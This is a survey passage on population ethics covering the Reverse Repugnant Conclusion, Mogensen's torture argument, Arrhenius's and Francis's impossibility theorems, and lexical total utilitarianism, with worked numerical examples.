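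### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Mogensen reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson did not see why the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. One can argue for the conclusion in small steps by adapting an argument Arrhenius gives about lives worth living. It seems worse for twenty billion people to live at −99 than for ten billion to live at −100, and worse still for forty billion to live at −98. If doubling the population always outweighs one unit of relief, 98 steps lead from A-minus to an astronomically large population at −2, which transitivity implies is worse. Someone who accepts transitivity but denies the conclusion must hold that, at some step, one unit of relief outweighs any increase in numbers. It is hard to believe this about any particular step, but many people will find the conclusion harder to believe.

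Mulgan mainly argues that a common defence of the original Repugnant Conclusion makes the reverse conclusion worse. If comfortable people today are seldom far above the neutral level, as Tännsjö argues, then lives just below that level are also only slightly worse than ours. Total utilitarianism then implies that a vast number of people living almost as comfortably as we do would be worse than ten billion people in agony. Lowering the neutral level makes this easier to accept, but makes life in the crowded world of the original conclusion drabber. Mulgan concludes that adjusting the neutral level cannot save total utilitarianism.

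Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the first trilemma but makes the second harder. Under total utilitarianism, 500 billion lives at −2 are as bad as A-minus. With a critical level of 5, each of those lives counts as −7 and A-minus as −1,050 billion, so 150 billion lives are enough. Defenders could set the neutral level so low that even a life just below it would be quite bad, and rely on the critical level to block the original conclusion. Mulgan replies that this barely differs in practice from adopting a negative critical level, and that both lead to an implausibly broad zone of indifference.

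### Mogensen's argument about torture

Rejecting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion also affects how we weigh suffering against happiness. Mogensen starts with a strong version of this rejection, that some number of tortured lives (say, ten billion) is worse than any number of lives just short of worth living. His other main premise is that adding any group of happy people makes things worse if enough people with even slightly bad lives are added with them.

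Carlson also assumes transitivity, completeness and separability. Separability means that adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change how they rank against each other.

1. One tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that it were at least as good as a million of them. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as two million slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which would be at least as good as ten thousand trillion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the strong denial. So one tortured life is not at least as good as any number of slightly bad lives, and by completeness it is worse.
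2. For any number of blissful lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them.
3. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the outcome worse still. So it is worse to add even a single tortured life, however many blissful lives come with it.

Mogensen does not endorse this result, which he calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. Its most serious problem is that it seems to favour extinction, because at least one future life will almost certainly be terrible. He mentions two points that could make this problem less serious. The threshold for a tortured life might be so low that nobody will ever fall below it, and a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what we should do.

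Some readers may think that Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, supports the result. Mogensen suspects that we object to how the city treats the child. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, but that rescuing her would end that happiness.

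Giving up completeness blocks only the first step. We can still conclude that no number of blissful lives makes up for ten billion tortured ones. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people, of whom ten billion would be a tiny fraction. Giving up separability means that the value of adding people can depend on lives we cannot affect. Parfit thought it absurd that research on ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have children.

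One could also reject both the strong denial and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by leaving populations of tortured lives and large enough populations of slightly bad lives unranked. Given the Negative Mere Addition Principle, rejecting both requires this incompleteness. If ten billion tortured lives were at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, they would be better than any larger number, as the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion implies. But Mogensen shows that his other premises would still imply that a future with enough tortured lives is no better than immediate extinction, however many blissful lives it also contains.

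This leaves two more promising responses, which are to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion or to deny that enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones. Lexical total utilitarianism, which Mogensen traces partly to later work by Carlson, gives the second response. It gives each life one score for deep matters, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for more trivial goods and bads. It adds up each kind of score separately, and the trivial total matters only when the deep totals are tied. A life just short of worth living scores zero on deep matters, so no number of such lives can outweigh one life with a positive deep score, or be as bad as one with a negative deep score.

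The theory avoids both repugnant conclusions. Under it, the ten billion people in agony now give Mixed a lower average than Z-minus, so the mirrored principle no longer ranks Z-minus below Mixed. A drawback is that the slightest difference on deep matters overrides any difference on trivial ones. *Totalism without Repugnance*, by Nebel, proposes a more complicated ordering that requires a non-trivial advantage on deep matters, but this ordering leaves some populations unranked.

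Mogensen thinks the choice could affect whether the world now contains more good than bad. About 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time, and many fish die soon after hatching. If these animals' lives are slightly bad, and enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones, animal suffering could easily outweigh everything good in human lives. If lexical total utilitarianism is right, the best human lives could outweigh any number of slightly bad ones.

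## Does rejecting the Mere Addition Principle avoid Arrhenius's impossibility theorems?

In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) noted that earlier results like the first trilemma all invoke some version of the Mere Addition Principle. Anyone who doubts the principle can treat such a result as another reason to reject it, as Carlson was willing to do. Arrhenius therefore looked for contradictions among claims that people who doubt the principle would still want to keep.

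### The theorem of 2000

In his 2000 paper, Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking of populations can satisfy three principles and also avoid three conclusions. The principles are:

- Dominance. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
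- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

The three conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Avoiding it is a slightly weaker requirement than Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, which requires the equal population to be better.

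The proof compares seven populations. In the illustration below, lives at levels 1 to 4 count as barely worth living. Suppose that no population of barely worthwhile lives is better than ten billion excellent lives, and that ten billion is also a large enough *n* for Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.

| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 |
| B | A, plus 10 billion and one people at 4 |
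| C | A, plus 1,990 billion at 3 |
| D | 2,000 billion at 4 |
| E | A, plus 10 billion at 100 and one person at −1 |
| F | A, plus 10 billion at 100 and 1,980 billion at 1 |
| G | 2,000 billion at 2 |

1. A is at least as good as D, since we are avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. D is at least as good as C, since D is equal and has a higher average (4 rather than about 3.5). So A is at least as good as C.
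2. B is at least as good as C. Suppose instead that B is worse than C. Then B is also worse than A, which means it was bad to add the people at level 4. By the Addition Principle, adding a larger number at level 3 is at least as bad, so B is at least as good as C after all.
3. E is at least as good as B, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, and C is better than G, by Dominance. Together with step 2, this makes E better than G.
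4. G is at least as good as F, since G is equal and has a higher average (2 rather than 1.99). F is at least as good as E, since we are avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. So G is at least as good as E, which contradicts step 3.

Carlson can easily answer this theorem by saying that E is better than F and rejecting step 4. Nearly everyone in E has an excellent life and one person is just below neutral, while the vast majority in F have lives barely worth living. E and F therefore differ in almost exactly the same way as the two enlarged populations he used to defend the Sadistic Conclusion.

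There are other ways to avoid the theorems. Arrhenius concedes that the proof fails without completeness, because D and A could then be unrankable even if D is not better than A. Knutsson rejects the trade-off in Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, which most of Arrhenius's theorems assume in some form. He thinks it would be immoral to raise some people from positive to higher positive welfare if someone else would have negative welfare as a result, so the theorems are no problem for views like his. But few people would deny the principle, since it only requires that we should tolerate one slightly bad life for the sake of some number of excellent lives, however large.

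### Weaker conditions

Arrhenius's later theorems ask for less. The table sets their conditions beside the claims of the first trilemma.

| Claim in the first trilemma | Later condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mere Addition Principle | Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones |
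| Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Inequality Aversion | Enough gains for the worst-off can make up for the losses of the best-off when everyone moves to a level in between |
| | Non-Elitism | The same, but only for a slight loss to one person |
| Denial of the Repugnant Conclusion | Quality | Some equal population of excellent lives is better than any population of lives barely worth living |
| | Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living |

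Weak Quality Addition is aimed at people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Under total utilitarianism, a billion people at −100 and 1,200 billion at level 1 are together better than ten billion at level 100, because the total is 1,100 billion rather than 1,000 billion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the general version the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and points out that someone could reject it but accept the Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering extra weight. Weak Quality Addition is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since it has to hold whatever other people exist, though the numbers can vary with who they are.

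Non-Elitism looks much more modest than Inequality Aversion, but it leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one person is at level 100 and many others are at level 1. According to Non-Elitism, there is some number of those others, say ten, such that it would be at least as good if all eleven people were at 99. If three people start at 100, making this trade for each of them produces 33 people at 99. Trading again for each of those 33, with 330 more people from level 1, produces 363 people at 98. Each round multiplies the group by eleven, and after 98 rounds everyone in it is at level 2. Starting with ten billion people at 100, this takes about 10¹¹² people. That number is finite, so transitivity implies that the equal population at level 2 is at least as good as the original unequal one.

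Arrhenius's 2011 theorem shows that no ranking meets all of Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism, Weak Quality Addition, Egalitarian Dominance and General Non-Extreme Priority. Egalitarian Dominance is the Dominance Principle restricted to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal. General Non-Extreme Priority requires that giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely worthwhile ones be at least as good as making one other person slightly better off, whatever her level of welfare.

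This proof doesn't assume completeness or use averages, and it allows that some lives can't be compared in welfare. Parfit's suggestion that A and A+ are unranked doesn't avoid the theorem, because the conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, and leaving such a pair unranked violates them. Critical-band utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 5 violates two of the conditions. At a critical level of 5, enough lives at level 1 are worse than any given number of terrible lives, contrary to Weak Non-Sadism. At a critical level of 0, enough lives at level 1 outweigh excellent lives even with the terrible lives included, contrary to Weak Quality Addition.

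### What Carlson would have to reject

Someone who gives up mere addition and keeps the rest of Carlson's answer will presumably want to reject Weak Non-Sadism. This condition requires only that some addition of bad lives, perhaps a trillion people in lifelong agony, is so bad that no addition of good lives is worse. The mild sadistic comparison Carlson defended is compatible with this condition, so accepting that comparison is not enough to reject it. Rejecting it means accepting that, however much torment is added, some addition of good lives would be worse.

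Tomi Francis has argued that rejecting mere addition leads fairly naturally to the terrible-sounding conclusion that adding lives worth living is sometimes not at least as good as adding terrible lives. A+ has ten billion people at level 100 and 990 billion at level 1, while Z has 1,000 billion at level 2. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion who keep Non-Anti-Egalitarianism think A+ is worse than Z. Suppose we instead add a million people at −100 to A, which contains only the ten billion people at level 100. The resulting population has ten thousand excellent lives for every terrible one, and someone unimpressed by Z might well think it no worse than Z. If so, transitivity implies that A+ is not at least as good as A with the million terrible lives. The same reasoning works for any number of terrible lives, provided that A is large enough.

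Weak Non-Sadism is therefore less independent of the Mere Addition Principle than it first appears. If adding good lives can make a very good world much worse, it is not so surprising that adding them can be worse than adding some terrible lives. But this second claim goes well beyond what Carlson defended. His example depended partly on nobody being very unhappy, whereas here a million people are very unhappy. Their misery is easy to overlook only because so many other people are happy.

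Carlson's position might seem safe if he restricts the sadistic comparisons to cases like this. He could say that terrible lives may be the less bad addition to an excellent population, but that a population of *only* terrible lives is worse than one of only good lives.

### The Additive Impossibility Result

Francis's own theorem, in *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, rules out this position. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, presents the theorem as a problem even for those who deny both mere addition and the related limits on how bad it can be to add happy people. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists the paper in the November 2026 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*.

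Francis replaces Weak Non-Sadism with a non-additive version, on which some population of bad lives is worse, taken by itself, than any population of good lives. He pairs this with an additive condition against repugnance. For any welfare level at which life is barely worth living, there must be a number of excellent lives and a number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is always better than adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives at that level. Unlike in Weak Quality Addition, these numbers must be the same for every background population. The other conditions are versions of Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, and two structural assumptions discussed below.

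The proof goes round in a circle, with each population better than the one before:

1. Everyone has a life barely worth living.
2. Most of these people are very slightly better off, and the rest have terrible lives. Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority together imply that this is an improvement if the first group is large enough.
3. Some of the terrible lives remain, but a group of excellent lives takes the place of everyone else. This is better by the condition against repugnance.
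4. Everyone from the third population has a bad life, though not quite as bad as the terrible ones. If there were enough terrible lives to begin with, repeated use of Non-Elitism makes this better again.

The non-additive condition implies that the first population is better than the fourth, since everyone in the first has a good life and everyone in the fourth has a bad one. The comparisons then form a cycle, which makes each population worse than itself.

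The two earlier theories that reject mere addition violate different conditions. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks a large enough population of slightly good lives below any population of tormented lives, which violates the non-additive condition. Ng's Theory X' satisfies that condition but violates the one against repugnance. If enough people in the background are miserable, adding a fixed number of excellent lives hardly changes the average, while adding a huge number of drab lives raises it to nearly 1, even if some terrible lives are among them. So Carlson's followers have to accept something like one of these results or give up one of the conditions about distribution. Francis would accept a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which he admits is not a popular choice.

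### Giving up transitivity

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, argues that we cannot escape the theorems by letting the ranking run in a circle, which was Rendall's response to the Mere Addition Paradox. He uses a simple version of the paradox in which the people in the original population, A, become better off when newcomers arrive. The enlarged population is better than A, an equal population of drab lives is better than the enlarged one, and A is better than the equal population. These three judgments contradict each other only if "better than" is transitive.

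A problem arises when someone has to choose among the three outcomes. If an action is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, no available action is right, so anything the agent does is wrong. One could accept this as a genuine moral dilemma, but Arrhenius thinks an adequate morality must always make it possible to avoid acting wrongly. One could instead say that none of the actions is right or wrong, but then the theory gives no guidance where we might want it most. Arrhenius also argues that the paradoxes return when we state the conditions as claims about how to act, and that stating them this way yields versions of the original theorems that don't need transitivity.

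Francis assumes only acyclicity, which rules out a chain of populations that gets better at every step and ends where it began. He thinks acyclicity is harder to give up than transitivity, because circular preferences are what expose someone to the kind of exploitation Huemer described.

Others have studied choices directly instead of ranking outcomes. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart finds that the Mere Addition Paradox survives if choices are path independent, meaning that choosing from a whole set gives the same result as choosing from parts of the set and then choosing among the winners. In *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations* (2025), Cato derives the paradox from still weaker properties. But he also constructs a choice rule that avoids it, so there is some room to escape the paradox by weakening the requirements on choice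 far enough.

### Lexical views

The most promising way to avoid the theorems is to adopt a view on which a life's welfare is not a single number, such as the lexical total utilitarianism discussed under the second trilemma. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, gives each life a pair of whole-number scores (*h*, *l*) for higher and lower goods. Between lives and between population totals, *l* matters only when the *h* scores are equal.

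Suppose that excellent lives are at (1, 0) and lives barely worth living are at (0, 2), where the first number counts higher goods and the second counts lower goods. Ten billion excellent lives contain ten billion units of higher goods, and any number of lives barely worth living contain none, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also satisfies Non-Elitism, because a slight loss is a loss of lower goods, which enough gains elsewhere can make up for. But the repeated trades that led from Non-Elitism to Inequality Aversion no longer work, because taking away one unit of lower goods at a time leads from (1, 0) to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on, and never reaches (0, 2).

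An assumption that Thornley and Francis call Finite Fine-Grainedness fails. It is the claim that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. Thornley notes that all six of Arrhenius's theorems need it, either for the proof or to make the conditions plausible. Arrhenius had assumed that only finitely many levels lie between any two. He argued that this doesn't matter, because if there were always a further level in between, we could pick out a finite series as finely spaced as we like. But on a lexical view, any such series from (1, 0) to (0, 2) includes a step at which someone loses a higher good, and that loss may not be slight.

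In *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, Baker (2025) says lexical views are popular because they can avoid the repugnant conclusions for both good and bad lives while meeting Arrhenius's conditions. They also make Carlson's original answer unnecessary. On these views, adding a life worth living always makes things better, so A+ is better than A. A+ is also better than Z, because it contains higher goods and Z contains none. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism does not imply that Z is better than A+, since Z no longer has the higher average.

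Carlson later worked on this response. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015), he called Arrhenius's theorems the most impressive and important results of their kind that he knew of. Thornley cites the published version, from 2022, as one of the sources of the lexical view. Francis objects to this view by imagining that we make one second of an excellent life slightly more painful, or extend the life by a second. Each change seems slight, but enough of them would produce an extremely long life of constant agony. Francis reports Carlson's answer that a little more pain can sometimes cause a sharp drop in welfare, through a threshold or holistic effect. Francis suggests that this might happen if the pain made some important good impossible, but he thinks such goods would fade gradually. If severe pain rules out enjoying a friendship, slightly less severe pain should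 already have spoiled most of it.

It is hard to say who is right, partly because there may be no precise point at which a life stops containing a higher good. *Topics in population ethics* (Thomas 2016) argues that some of the theorems have little more force than a sorites argument, such as the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. *Some possibilities in population axiology* (Thomas 2018) also questions whether the supposedly egalitarian condition in some of them is egalitarian. On a lexical view, Inequality Aversion would require people to give up everything that makes their lives excellent so that others could have slightly more pleasure, which is more than most egalitarians would ask.

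Thornley argues that lexical theorists must accept one of two unattractive claims. The first is that a single good life can be better than any number of good lives that are only slightly worse. The second is that enough of the slightly worse lives can be not worse than any number of the better ones, even though no number of them is better than a single better life. But he thinks those who hold that enough good lives can outweigh anything face a similar choice. Either two hangnails' worth of pain can turn a long and eventful life from one that improves a population into one that makes it worse, or, for any wonderful population and any awful one, some third population cannot be ranked against either. Thornley's example of the second option is that God could create a Purgatory no worse than Heaven and no better than Hell.

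Risk causes more serious trouble for lexical views. Suppose a policy would give billions of people much more pleasure, but would raise someone's chance of losing a higher good by one in a trillion. If we rank policies by expected scores, the lexical view condemns this one however many people benefit. Thornley replaces some of Arrhenius's conditions with versions on which a large enough benefit to others can make up for a slight increase in one person's risk. These versions are plausible even if Finite Fine-Grainedness is false, and he proves that no ranking of risky prospects can satisfy both them and Arrhenius's remaining conditions. A lexical theorist could keep the view for outcomes and adopt another rule for risk, perhaps one that ignores very small probabilities. But almost every real decision that affects who will exist involves risk, so the theorist would have to use that other rule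 in almost all of them.
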